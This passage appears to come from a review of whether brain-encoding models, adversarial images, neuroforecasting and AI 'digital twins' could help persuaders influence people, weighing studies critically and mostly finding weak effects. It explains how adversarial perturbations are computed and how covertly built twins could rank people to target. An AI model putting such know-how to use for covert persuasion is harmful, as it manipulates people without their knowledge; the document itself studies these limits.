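The successful stories worked mostly through their subject matter. For example, a brain area that responds to food became more active when a person read about cooking. This helps neuroscientists learn what the area does, and the short explanation makes the finding easy to check. But an advertiser can already choose to write about cooking, and activity in that area doesn't show whether the reader wanted to cook or buy anything.

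### Designing pictures

An experiment on the amygdala allows a more direct comparison with what someone could do without the design tool. The amygdala is a structure deep in the brain with a central role in anxiety and other emotional conditions. In *NeuroVolve*, Chen, Jamison and colleagues (2025) used encoding models from eight people to design images that should raise or lower amygdala activity. They started with 65 photographs whose predicted effect was close to zero. For each photograph, they adjusted a compact numerical description of it to change the predicted response, and an image generator turned the result back into a picture. They also used a separate set of encoding models to pick, from 72,000 photographs, the 65 with the highest predicted response and the 65 with the lowest.

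Six new people saw all of these images twice in the scanner. The images designed to raise amygdala activity raised it more than the photographs they started from, but no more than the best ordinary photographs. The images designed to lower activity produced a lower average than the starting photographs, but the difference was not statistically significant. Most of the successful designs showed faces with strong expressions, often with open mouths and visible teeth, which psychologists have long associated with the amygdala.

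Designing images therefore had no measurable advantage over searching a large photo library with an encoding model. The experiment didn't include a picture editor choosing emotional faces by eye, so it is unclear whether the encoding model itself gave any advantage. The main statistical tests also treated the images, not the six viewers, as the sample, which leaves open how much the effect would vary between viewers.

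Chen and colleagues also designed images for particular individuals and visual regions, but tested these only against a second set of encoding models. They cite their earlier work, in which images tailored to the viewer produced stronger responses than images tailored to someone else, but only in some higher visual regions. *MindPilot* (2026) uses the person's own EEG, instead of a surrogate model, to guide the generation of the next image. However, a separate task on regulating emotion used participants' ratings of the images instead of EEG. A persuader who can ask people how they feel, or track what they click, may not need to measure brain activity.

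### Images computed to fool machines

Everything so far concerns brain activity. Research on adversarial images measures what people report seeing, and it is the closest thing to an experimental test of the shared-weakness route. An image classifier gives each possible category a probability. Anyone with access to the network can calculate how a change to each pixel would affect these probabilities, and can then alter all the pixels slightly to produce a chosen mistake. For an image *x* and a false category *A*, the aim is to find the change δ that

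maximises log *p*(*A* | *x* + δ), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value *i*.

The limit ε keeps the change to the image small. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and with ε = 2 a network may label an elephant as a clock while a person sees the same elephant as before.

In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) found that such changes have a small effect on people, though researchers had generally assumed they have none. In their most informative experiment, 389 people saw two copies of the same picture side by side for as long as they liked. The picture might be of an omelette, with one copy altered so that networks would lean towards "cat" and the other so that they would lean towards "truck". In some blocks of trials, people were asked which copy looked more like a cat, and in others, which looked more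 like a truck. Because both questions used the same pair, a general preference for the sharper or less distorted copy can't explain the result.

On average across all strengths of change, people chose the copy that the networks favoured about 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. With the smallest change, they chose it on 52% of trials, compared with 85.3% for a network that had played no part in computing the changes. Participants could still recognise what the altered pictures showed, and made few errors even at ε = 16 when they had to classify a single image.

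In another experiment, 38 people saw images with larger changes (ε = 32) for a fraction of a second and had to choose between the true category and the false one. Their error rate was roughly 4 to 9 percentage points higher than when the researchers added the same change upside down. Veerabadran and colleagues concede that some of this increase may have occurred because the changes covered useful details.

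The bias appeared whether the changes came from convolutional networks, whose design is partly based on the visual system, or from self-attention networks, whose design is not. Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical regularities in natural images. On this account, both use information about what pictures of cats tend to contain, but they need not process it in the same way. The result is still evidence for the shared-weakness route, since changes designed to exploit machines also influenced people, though much more weakly.

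### Does agreement depend on the options?

An earlier dispute is a reason to interpret forced-choice results carefully. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) used images that look like abstract patterns or television static but that networks confidently label as objects. In one experiment, participants chose from 48 labels, and about 90% of them chose the network's label more often than expected by chance.

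Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, showed that this agreement was weak. Participants counted as agreeing with the machine if they matched it on at least two of 48 images, and half of those who matched it on one image were counted too. By this measure, about 45% of participants would count as agreeing even if they were blindfolded. The average participant matched the machine on about 10% of images, compared with 2% by chance, and none of the 335 participants in the two versions of the experiment matched it on half or more.

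They then tested how the choice of labels affected the results. Participants saw ten of the images, each with the machine's label and three others. When the other labels were random, people picked the machine's label 49.8% of the time. When the others also fitted the image's obvious features, the figure fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. For example, one image contained a glowing orange curve that the network labelled a volcano. "Volcano" is an easy choice if the alternatives have nothing orange about them, but a much harder one next to "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". People had mostly been ruling out labels that didn't fit, rather than recognizing the object the network had identified.

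This critique doesn't refute the results of Veerabadran and colleagues, because it came out three years earlier and concerns a different kind of image. Asking two questions about the same pair of images also shows that the bias depends on which category participants are asked about. But participants could not answer "neither", which is surely what most people would say if asked which of two omelettes looks more like a cat. The forced choice makes a very faint influence measurable by removing nearly everything else that normally decides what someone sees.

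### Better surrogates, and where they fail

Other work has produced much larger effects with a different kind of network. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) compared ordinary networks with "robustified" ones, which resist adversarial changes. Small changes computed from the ordinary networks barely affected what people reported seeing in a picture. Small changes computed from the robustified networks strongly altered those reports, and could direct them towards a category the researchers had picked in advance. Control over perception therefore depends heavily on the network used to compute the changes, and the weak effects of ordinary networks are not an upper limit.

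Robust networks still categorize some images differently from people, and a search can find such images. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used four robust networks to generate 1,008 images, each of which two of the networks confidently labelled differently, for instance as a lion and a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each network matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on the images designed to make it disagree with another network, whereas the majority choice of the other participants matched them at least 85% of the time.

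The networks' average score of 50% makes them look worse than they are. For each image, two networks gave different answers and people could choose only between those two, so one network was always right and the other wrong, and the average had to be 50%. The more informative result is that none of the four networks did noticeably better than the others, although people largely agreed on what they saw. In a fairer comparison, 17 other robust networks that weren't used to make the images agreed with a typical participant 67.3% of the time, while two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

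A manipulator's search for the most extreme score could accidentally select content on which models disagree. The obvious precaution is to use several models and keep only what works on all of them. Most of these experiments used something similar. Veerabadran and colleagues computed their changes from a group of networks, Chen and colleagues checked their designs with a second set of encoding models, and Antonello and colleagues found that agreement between two encoding models best predicted which voxels would respond. But the precaution can fail when all the models share a flaw. Dujmović and colleagues selected 20 images that at least nine of ten networks labelled in the same way. When people were also offered competing labels, they chose the networks' label slightly less often than chance.

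Fitting a surrogate to an individual seems possible with ordinary data, though the gains so far are small. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 18 people each judge about 500 ambiguous images of handwritten digits, and adjusted a network to imitate each person's judgements. For each pair of people, they then generated images that one person should read as one digit and the other as another, such as a 3 and a 7. The pair split between the two intended digits about 3% more often with these images than with the originals. When they split, each person chose the digit intended for them about 12% more often. This method needs no scanner, so it is much easier to imagine outside a laboratory than one that requires an hour of fMRI. But the images were ambiguous to begin with, and the participants had no stake in which digit they saw.

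Veerabadran and colleagues raise the possibility of misuse. A weak influence could matter if someone applied it automatically to a very large audience. A bias of two percentage points would change 20,000 choices in a million, provided that people were choosing between two near-identical pictures and had no other basis for choosing. Their results suggest that someone could make a photograph of a politician look very slightly more like a cat. They note that it is unknown whether the same method could make the politician look more trustworthy. The experiments with sentences, stories and designed pictures changed average activity in parts of the brain in groups of two to six people. None of these studies tested whether the material changed what anyone believed.

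## Does a brain response tell us what people will think or do?

Brain activity is useful to a persuader only if it correlates with what people think or do, such as clicking, donating or changing their minds. The best evidence that it does comes from real brain scans, in a method called neuroforecasting. Researchers scan a few dozen people as they view messages, products or videos, then use their average brain activity to predict how a much larger audience will respond to the same items.

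### Forecasting a crowd from a few scans

In *Brain activity explains message effectiveness*, Scholz, Chan and colleagues (2025) brought much of this work together in a mega-analysis, reprocessing the raw data from earlier experiments instead of combining published results. They pooled 16 fMRI datasets, with 572 participants, 739 messages and 21,688 trials. The messages included health campaigns, crowdfunding appeals and film trailers. For the people in the scanner, "effectiveness" usually meant their own ratings, such as how much they liked a message or whether they intended to act on it. For large audiences, it meant measures such as clicks, donations and views. The scanned participants' activity in regions involved in reward, such as the nucleus accumbens, and in regions involved in mentalizing (thinking about what is going on in people's minds) was associated with effectiveness in both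 groups.

The effect was small. *Neuroimaging data reveals a "common currency" for effective communication* (Dolan, 2026) reports a Cohen's *d* of 0.22 for large audiences. Cohen's *d* expresses the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations, and by the usual conversion a value of 0.22 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.11. Brain activity would then account for just over 1% of the variation in how well messages did. Someone who used it to pick the better of two messages would be right between 53% and 54% of the time. These figures are averages. The link was stronger in some fields than in others, and the researchers could not explain why.

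*Brain Activity Reveals What Makes Persuasive Messages Stick*, from the Annenberg School for Communication, reports that in an exploratory part of the analysis, brain activity linked to emotion tracked how well messages did with large audiences but did not predict how the scanned people responded. Scholz suggests there that low-level emotional responses may be more universal, and so generalise better from a few brains to a crowd. But the scanned people mostly gave opinions, while the large audiences clicked, donated and watched. A shocking video can attract clicks from people who would rate it poorly, so the mismatch may be between opinions and behaviour and have little to do with the size of the audience. Under either explanation, the finding would help someone addressing a crowd more than someone targeting one person.

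Genevsky, Tong and Knutson (2025), in *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice*, offer an explanation of how brain activity could forecast a crowd better than the scanned people's own choices. They write the value that person *i* places on option *o* as

*U*ᵢₒ = *V*ₐₒ + *V*ᵢₒ,

where *V*ₐₒ is common to everyone and *V*ᵢₒ is peculiar to that person. A choice reflects both parts. In a small sample the personal parts don't fully average out, and in an unrepresentative sample they can push the forecast in the wrong direction. A brain region that responds mainly to the shared part would avoid both problems.

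One study used scans of 32 people who had decided whether to fund each of 36 film projects from Kickstarter, knowing that one of their decisions would be carried out with real money. Then 2,956 people online chose between pairs of the same projects. The scanned group's choices explained 10% of the variation in how popular the projects were online. Activity in the nucleus accumbens and the medial prefrontal cortex explained 25%, and choices and brain activity together explained 31%. In a second experiment, with 32 YouTube clips and 33 scanned people, the figures were 0.5% for choices, 22% for brain activity and 23% for both together.

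Only activity in the nucleus accumbens contributed significantly to these forecasts. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex predicted what each scanned person chose, but not what the crowd preferred. It also varied more from person to person, which fits the idea that it reflects personal considerations. The scanned group's choices explained only 8% of the variation in the crowdfunding projects' popularity among the online participants who least resembled that group, compared with 19% among those who resembled it most. Brain activity explained about the same amount in both, at 23% and 21%.

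The explanation is plausible, but these percentages probably overstate what a forecaster would achieve. Genevsky and colleagues scored each regression on the same 36 projects or 32 clips they had fitted it to, so the forecasts were tested on new people but not on new projects or clips. The "crowd" was 2,956 online participants answering questions, and a marketer could learn their preferences by asking them directly. Those preferences also correlated only weakly with how the projects and clips had done in the real world (0.12 and 0.24, neither significant).

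### What a scan adds to a survey

A scan is worth its cost only if it reveals something that people wouldn't report. In the mega-analysis, activity in mentalizing regions still predicted how well messages did with large audiences after Scholz and colleagues accounted for participants' own ratings. A study of a single campaign shows how much the improvement in prediction from brain data can depend on the survey.

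Schmälzle, Cooper and colleagues (2020), in *The Effectiveness of Online Messages for Promoting Smoking Cessation Resources*, scanned 42 smokers as they watched 23 web banners from a national campaign, and had 44 other smokers rate the same banners online. Websites had shown the banners about 135 million times, and between 0.08% and 0.57% of viewings led to a click, depending on the banner. Average activity in reward regions had no detectable relation to clicks. But banners tended to receive fewer clicks when they more strongly evoked a whole-brain pattern that earlier researchers had developed as a signature of negative emotion (a correlation of −0.66).

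Smokers' ratings of how negative a banner made them feel explained 33% of the variation in the banners' ranking by clicks. Adding the brain pattern raised this to 45%, an improvement of borderline significance. Ratings of how vividly the banner made people imagine reasons *not* to quit explained 65% on their own, and 73% with the matching brain pattern added. The vividness question alone therefore predicted clicks better than the negativity question and a brain scan combined. These figures are rough, because Schmälzle and colleagues had only 22 banners after excluding one with few viewings, and because adding any predictor to a regression slightly raises the share of variation it explains.

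*Predicting entrepreneur fundraising success from focus group EEG data* (2026) reports a larger advantage for brain activity. Researchers recorded EEG from viewers watching entrepreneurs' pitches. The difference between left and right frontal activity correlated at 0.66 with the funds raised, compared with 0.46 for the viewers' own predictions. However, the reported *p*-values imply a sample of only about 14 pitches, too few to establish that the first correlation is really higher than the second.

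### Predictions without a scanner

A brain scan records how real people reacted to a particular message, whereas a prediction from TRIBE v2 adds no new evidence about anyone's reaction. The prediction could still be useful if the model has learned from brain data which features of a video matter to people. Neuroforecasting studies don't show that the model has learned this. Ramsøy (2026) stresses in *From metric to model* that these studies scanned people for every new set of items and never produced a system that could work without new scans.

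Barada Sahu and Shivesh Pandey put the scanner-free version to the test in July 2026, in *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay*. They cite the article on the original TRIBE, but the released model they name is TRIBE v2. For the first 60 seconds of 48 videos, they took the predicted activity *P* at each of the model's *V* points on the brain's surface and combined it into one number for each second *t*:

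*e*ₜ = √( (1/*V*) Σᵥ *P*ₜ,ᵥ² ).

This number is high when the model predicts strong activity, positive or negative, across much of the surface. They compared it with YouTube's "most replayed" graph, which shows the parts of a video that viewers return to.

Viewers often replay openings, and the predicted response often declines over a clip, so the two curves could match whatever the video contained. Sahu and Pandey therefore removed any smooth quadratic trend over time from each curve and correlated what remained. The average correlation was 0.058, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.15. The loudness of the soundtrack scored 0.040, a difference well within chance. The data rule out an average correlation above about 0.14, which would explain 2% of the variance, but not one of 0.1 or less. Noise in the replay graphs can't explain the result, because a perfect predictor could have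 reached about 0.9. Analyzing visual, auditory, frontal and other networks separately did not improve the match.

One analysis by Sahu and Pandey seemed to succeed at first because it had learned the typical shape of a replay graph. They trained a regression to predict the graph from the full pattern of predicted brain activity, leaving out one video at a time and testing on that video. The correlation was 0.47, but they got the same result without the brain predictions by using the average replay curve of the other videos, after the same correction for trend. That correction used a quadratic trend, which was too simple to remove the typical shape. With a more flexible correction for position, the correlation fell to 0.14, and the predictions matched a video's own replay graph no better than they matched the graphs of other videos (0.15).

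Sahu and Pandey attribute the failure to averaging. TRIBE v2 learned what many people's responses have in common, and the released version has no settings for individuals, so they argue that it averages out the variation that behaviour depends on. They found a hint of this when they trained a regression on the model's visual input. It matched a video's own replay graph slightly better than the graphs of other videos (0.12 against 0.05), though the difference was borderline significant.

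Averaging over people is a less convincing explanation than averaging over videos. A replay graph combines the behaviour of many viewers, so on Genevsky and colleagues' account, averaging brain responses should help to predict it, because the average keeps what people share. Sahu and Pandey also tried a method that doesn't average people together. They built separate encoding models for four individuals and measured how closely the predicted responses agreed from moment to moment, because earlier research had linked such agreement in real brains to audience preferences. The predicted agreement didn't track replays either, with a correlation of −0.04, though four fairly weak models may not have been enough.

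Another possible reason is that the test covered only the surface of the brain, which left out the nucleus accumbens, the region whose activity predicted crowdfunding and video choices. Sahu and Pandey acknowledge this as one of the two most important limits of their study, and propose an encoding model of deeper regions as the next step. The other limit is that replays are an imperfect measure of interest, since people also go back to catch something they missed.

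Another difference is that neuroforecasting usually compares whole items rather than moments within one item. When Sahu and Pandey compared whole videos, predicted activity had no significant relation to views or likes. But every video in the sample was already popular, with between 80,000 and 9 billion views, so a model that could tell popular videos from unpopular ones might still have failed this test.

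A more favourable result, also from July 2026, concerns memory. In *Predicted Cortex Is Not a Domain-General Prior*, Rodrigues (2026) used TRIBE v2's predicted brain responses to forecast how likely people were to recognise short video clips later. Rodrigues compared these forecasts with ones based on V-JEPA 2, the model that supplies TRIBE v2's visual input, which shows whether converting the video into predicted brain activity improves the forecast. On 820 clips from one collection, the brain predictions did better, with a rank correlation of 0.415 against 0.368. On 499 clips from another, they did worse, at 0.544 against 0.594. Rodrigues had hypothesised that they would do better on the second collection, and reports that this hypothesis failed.

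The reversal looks genuine, since it appeared in all ten of Rodrigues's random splits of the clips into training and test sets. TRIBE v2 can therefore make information about human responses easier to use than it is in the model's visual input. But it is hard to know in advance when this will happen. When Rodrigues trained on the larger collection and tested on the smaller one, the brain predictions scored only 0.139, compared with 0.450 for the visual input. Recent systems that do not use brain predictions reach about 0.67 to 0.74 on similar tests. People can also remember an advertisement without believing it.

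### Reading a mental state from a brain region

Brain activity alone is an unreliable guide to a person's mental state, because a brain region usually takes part in many kinds of mental process. A region involved in reward might be active, for example, even if the viewer doesn't want the product. Neuroscientists use the term "reverse inference" for reasoning backwards from activity in a region to a mental state.

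Suppose that a region is active in 80% of the moments when viewers want a product and in 40% of all other moments, and that viewers want the product in 20% of moments overall. By Bayes' rule,

*P*(wanting | active) = (0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.33.

Seeing the region active raises the probability that the viewer wants the product from 20% to 33%, so the viewer is still twice as likely not to want it. An experiment showing that desire activates the region would supply only the 80% chance of activity when the viewer wants the product. The 40% chance of activity when the viewer doesn't want it matters just as much, and estimating it requires knowing what else activates the region and how often those things happen while people watch advertisements.

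EEG signals can also accompany more than one mental process. Casiraghi, Zito and Russo (2026), in *From social cognition to consumption*, want to use EEG to detect when consumers are thinking about other people's minds. They note that one candidate signal, activity in the theta frequency band, also accompanies memorising and mental effort, while other research links thinking about others' minds to a different band. Similarly, in the experiment by Tuckute and colleagues, awkward sentences raised activity in the language network, which someone scoring the response could easily mistake for interest.

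Researchers can make such inferences more carefully. In *Neural Signals of Video Advertisement Liking*, Chan, Boksem and colleagues (2023) analysed brain scans of 113 people watching 85 advertisements. They estimated which mental processes were under way using Neurosynth, an automated tool based on many published brain studies. After the first three seconds of an advertisement, the estimates for emotion and memory already predicted how much people would later say they liked it, before any of the other estimates did. That prediction can be useful even if "emotion" is the wrong name for what the scans detected.

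*Brain neuromarkers predict self- and other-related mentalizing across adult, clinical, and developmental samples* describes a stricter approach. The researchers trained classifiers on scans of people who were thinking about themselves, thinking about someone else or doing a control task, then tested the classifiers on other datasets. They could then measure the error rate instead of guessing it, but only for the alternatives in the experiment. A classifier that can tell mentalizing from a control task might still confuse it with another mental process that occurs while someone watches an advertisement.

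These difficulties affect "engagement scores". Ramsøy, who works at the neuromarketing company Neurons, describes a comparison in which several companies measured responses to the same advertisements. Their engagement scores had little or no correlation, so most cannot have been measuring the same thing. Established measures may also fail on a new task. Marketers often treat frontal asymmetry in the alpha band of EEG as a sign of attraction to a product, but in an earlier study that Ramsøy cites, it had no significant relation to what people were willing to pay. A different frequency band did, but that study was small and still needs replication.

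A score based on TRIBE v2 has an additional source of error because the brain activity is itself a prediction. Ramsøy proposes that a system built only to predict an outcome should be named after that outcome, and that psychological labels should require separate evidence. A buyer can check a score called "predicted clicks" against clicks, but it is much less clear how they could tell that an "Emotional Engagement" score, like the one *Ad Brain Scorer* returns, was wrong. Sahu and Pandey also called their per-second number "engagement", but they treated the name as a hypothesis. They found that the number tracked replays no better than the soundtrack's volume did.

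## How well do AI models predict people's beliefs and choices?

Someone who wants to influence people could predict what they will say or do without using information about their brains. These predictions can be of four kinds. A campaign might want to predict what share of a country supports a carbon tax, how support differs between rural and urban voters, whether a particular voter supports it, or how much support would change if people read a certain message.

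Persuasion depends most on predicting the change a message causes, and a model can do that badly even if it is good at the other three. Suppose that 50% of voters support the tax and a message would raise this to 52%. One model predicts 60% without the message and 62% with it, so it is ten points too high both times but gets the size of the effect exactly right. Another model predicts 51% in both cases, so it is only one point out each time but wrongly predicts that the message has no effect.

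Researchers write the average effect of a message as

τ = E[*Y*(1) − *Y*(0)],

where *Y*(1) is the answer a person gives after reading the message and *Y*(0) is the answer the same person would have given otherwise. Nobody can observe both, so experimenters estimate τ by comparing groups chosen at random. This has an awkward consequence for digital twins. Researchers can check whether a twin gives the same answers as the original person, but they can't directly check whether a message would move the two by the same amount.

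### Populations and groups

Models predict averages fairly well. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system that predicts how groups of Europeans answer surveys, needs no interviews or individual records, and can run on a laptop. On new questions from familiar families of surveys, moving about 4.5% of the answers to different options would have made its predictions match the real results. That error is small, but so is the 5.6% error from using the national result for every group. The system also correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups 84.3% of the time, compared with 76.8% for a conventional statistical model.

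Training models on past experiments also improves their predictions. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, used 2.9 million answers from 400,491 people in 210 experiments. In studies left out of the training, their best model's predicted distribution of answers was 26% closer to the real one than before training.

The relationships between people's answers are harder to reproduce than the overall distribution of answers. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built personas from the backgrounds and earlier answers of people in a long-running Dutch survey, then compared the personas' answers with those people's later answers. The personas improved the match to the overall distribution of answers, especially on stable attributes and values, but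 they remained limited at predicting individuals and did not reproduce the relationships between answers. A campaign using such personas could therefore correctly estimate how many voters want lower taxes and how many distrust business, but misjudge how many hold both views.

### One person

The most encouraging results for digital twins come from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), which has since been updated with newer models. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, and the participants also filled in surveys. Park and colleagues then gave Claude Opus 5.5 one person's transcript and survey answers, and asked it to answer other questions from the General Social Survey as that person would.

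Each participant's AI twin chose that person's actual answer 72.8% of the time. Always choosing the most common answer would have been right 59.3% of the time. When participants answered the same questions again two weeks later, they matched their earlier answers 79.5% of the time, which suggests a rough limit on accuracy. The twins therefore closed about two-thirds of the gap between those two figures. Twins based on demographic facts alone scored 60.4%, barely above the 59.3% baseline.

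Most of the benefit didn't require the full two-hour interview. When Park and colleagues gave the model only a random fifth of each interview and no survey answers, accuracy fell from 69.4% to 67.1%. A twin of this kind is much easier to build than one that needs an hour in a brain scanner, though the participants agreed to talk and received $60.

The twins did not help predict choices that involved real money. In five economic games, such as deciding how much to share with someone else, the twins built from interviews and surveys missed by an average of 29% of the scale. Predicting the average choice for everyone missed by 28%. The two-hour interviews about people's lives seem to have revealed a lot about their opinions but little about how they would divide money.

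*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion. The researchers built digital twins of people who had already answered more than 500 questions, using those answers. They then put both the people and the twins through 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, including how willing someone was to share an article and how likely they were to apply for a job. The correlation between twins and people averaged only 0.20, which accounts for 4% of the variance.

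The same twins look much better on a second measure of accuracy that Peng and colleagues used, which is one minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale. The twins scored 74.8%, but twins given only demographic facts scored 74.6%, a model given no information about the person scored 73.4%, and random answers scored 62.9%. A company could therefore truthfully advertise its twins as "75% accurate" even if information about each person had barely improved their predictions.

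The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they asked different kinds of questions. Park and colleagues tested mostly social attitudes, and estimate that participants had stated the answer to about one question in ten during their interviews, and that the answers to about four in ten more could be inferred. Peng and colleagues asked about new situations, which is closer to what a persuader needs. Newer models may explain some of the difference in results, but probably not most of it, because Peng and colleagues also tried Gemini 3 Pro and other models and never got the average correlation above 0.232.

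Even weak twins may be good enough for choosing whom to approach, because that depends more on ranking people correctly than on predicting their exact answers. On one outcome, how little control people felt they had, the full data raised the correlation between predicted and actual answers from 0.105 to 0.555 while barely changing the average distance between them. At a more typical correlation of 0.20, the tenth of people with the highest predicted scores would have actual scores about 0.35 standard deviations above average, if scores follow a bell curve. This advantage is small, but getting it takes almost no extra effort once the twins exist.

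Simulated people also vary too little, and unusual opinions are the first to disappear. In 154 of the 164 outcomes, the twins' answers varied less than the real people's, and the twins' answers were closer to those of a model with no personal information than to those of the people they simulated. Park and colleagues found that simulations built from demographic facts had 70% of the real variation, rising to 87% with interviews and surveys.

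The flattening affects some groups more than others. Peng and colleagues' digital twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. Richer data can reduce these gaps. In Park and colleagues' study, accuracy differed by 7.9 percentage points between the best- and worst-predicted political groups when the model had only demographic facts, and by 5.2 points when it had interviews and surveys. The 5.2-point gap is no larger than the difference in how consistently the groups repeated their own answers two weeks later.

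### Twins built from what people leave behind

Someone building a digital twin in secret can't ask its subject for a two-hour interview, so they would have to use posts, purchases and other records. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models that had read a person's writing could fill in a personality questionnaire as that person would. In many cases the models' predictions stayed close to the average score for people in general. Such predictions can have a low average error because most people score near the average, but they fail for people with unusually high or low scores. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, though a limited one.

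Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanLLM*, trained models on more than 5.5 million records from Reddit, Twitter, Blogger and Amazon. The trained models beat the models they were built on at predicting what users would do or think next and at imitating how they write. Another language model, Llama 3.3, generated the training data and much of the test by turning each person's posts into a profile, a situation, and questions with answers. A correct prediction of an "inner thought" therefore matches Llama's interpretation of a post, which may differ from what the user was thinking.

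In a different project also called *HumanLLM*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 244 psychological patterns, such as the "spotlight effect", in which people overestimate how much others notice them. They had language models write 11,359 scenes in which several patterns interact, and trained smaller models to play the characters. Another model scored the performances against checklists. The smaller of their two systems scored 70.3% on combining patterns, ahead of a general model four times its size at 65.8%, while Gemini 3 Pro reached 85.1% without this training. The characters are fictional, so the scores measure how well a model can act out a bias, not whether it can tell which real person has one.

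Companies hold other data that might work better. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), no published study had yet built twins from the kind of mixed survey panels that market research firms already have, or from the records that companies collect through loyalty schemes and repeat surveys. Until someone tests such twins on choices people make later, there is little basis for judging how well a secretly built twin would predict them.

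### Centaur and its critics

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Llama 3.1, which they called Centaur, to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. Their data came from 160 experiments in which 60,092 people made about 10.7 million choices. They wrote out each participant's session as text, including the instructions, what the participant saw and every choice.

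Each model's score is the average of −log *p* for people left out of the training, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the choice the person actually made, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, Llama without the extra training scored 0.58, and specialised models from psychology scored 0.56. These scores mean that Centaur typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the specialised models. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also did better than Llama on changed versions of familiar tasks, such as one in which magic carpets replaced spaceships, and on a kind of logical reasoning absent from its training.

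Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, suspected that Centaur was using a shortcut. They took the four tasks on which it did best and replaced the instructions with an order to always choose the letter J. A model that followed this order would have predicted the real participants' choices badly, but Centaur still predicted them better than the specialised models did on all four tasks. Liu and Ding think it relies on patterns in the choices themselves, such as a tendency to repeat the last one. However, Centaur did better with the original instructions than with the false ones, so it wasn't ignoring the instructions completely.

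Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tested this explanation more widely with fourteen smaller models they trained on the same data. Across about 30 experiments, they blanked out what participants saw and the results of their choices, but kept the choices and the format of the text. This removed 75.7% of what the models had learned and left them doing worse than chance, so the choices alone were not enough to predict behaviour, at least for these models.

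Oh and Gobet also found that a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match Centaur, which has 70 billion, on familiar experiments, so imitating Centaur takes little compute. But on 18 new experiments, larger models did clearly better, and only three of the fourteen models trained on experimental data beat the best model without that training. The new experiments are more relevant to persuasion, because a persuader's message is usually a new situation too.

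Centaur also does poorly when it has to act without a real person's choices to follow. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, used a game with two options, one of which pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%. Halfway through, the odds swap. People usually notice and change their choice after several turns. A rule that repeats a person's last choice would predict most of what they do, but it would never switch if it played by itself. When Centaur played by itself, it switched only weakly, and in some runs not at all.

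Binz and colleagues reported that Centaur behaved like people when it ran by itself on three tasks. Namazova and colleagues found that its behaviour differed substantially from people's on one of these tasks, which tests whether people explore more when they have more turns left. The two teams summarised behaviour differently, which may account for part of the disagreement.

Some critics object to calling Centaur a model of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that it predicts behaviour without proposing any mechanism of cognition, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether matching human behaviour shows that a model shares human processes. The critics have a good case, but a model can serve as a surrogate for people without sharing their mechanisms. The more serious practical limit is that Centaur predicts best when it has seen a long run of someone's choices in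 the same task. A social media platform might have a comparable record of clicks, but most other persuaders don't. Centaur also did worse than GPT-4.1 when Peng and colleagues tried it as the basis for their twins.

### The effect of a message

Researchers can forecast an experiment's result by using a language model to simulate participants who see a message and participants who don't, then subtracting one group's average answer from the other's. They can also describe the experiment to a model and ask for the effect directly. Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues did prominent early work on this. Stanford HAI's *social science moves in silico* describes their work as testing language models against past randomised trials. *Nature* published the study in 2026. According to the economist Steve Bickley's summary, its main finding is that GPT-4 and similar models forecast the results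 of many social science experiments unexpectedly well.

Models from that period also predicted results well in other tests. In *Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 forecast the results of a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. Its forecasts correlated with the measured effects at 0.89, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reported 78% accuracy in predicting the outcomes of 276 field experiments, but worse performance on ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas, which are often the subjects of political persuasion.

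*The AI interviewer* summarises a study by Cui and colleagues in which GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects in 154 psychology experiments but only 47% of the interactions. A main effect is the average change that a treatment causes. An interaction is a case in which that change depends on something else, such as the person's age. Personalisation relies on interactions, because it helps only if different people respond best to different messages.

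One reason to distrust high scores is that the models may have been trained on the published results. Peng and colleagues found a sign of this when they tested whether people tend to stay with an option that is already selected for them. Their twins showed this tendency strongly in a classic version of the experiment, but not in a new version where people did show it.

*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) tested models only on results that appeared after their training data ended, which largely avoided the problem of models having already seen the results. The models received the researchers' published plans, could not search the web, and forecast the size of each effect. In the most recent test, GPT-6 Astra made 862 forecasts for 21 papers. Its average squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other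 papers and 0.040 for always predicting no effect. The models' forecasting skill is therefore real and extends to economic programmes as well as surveys.

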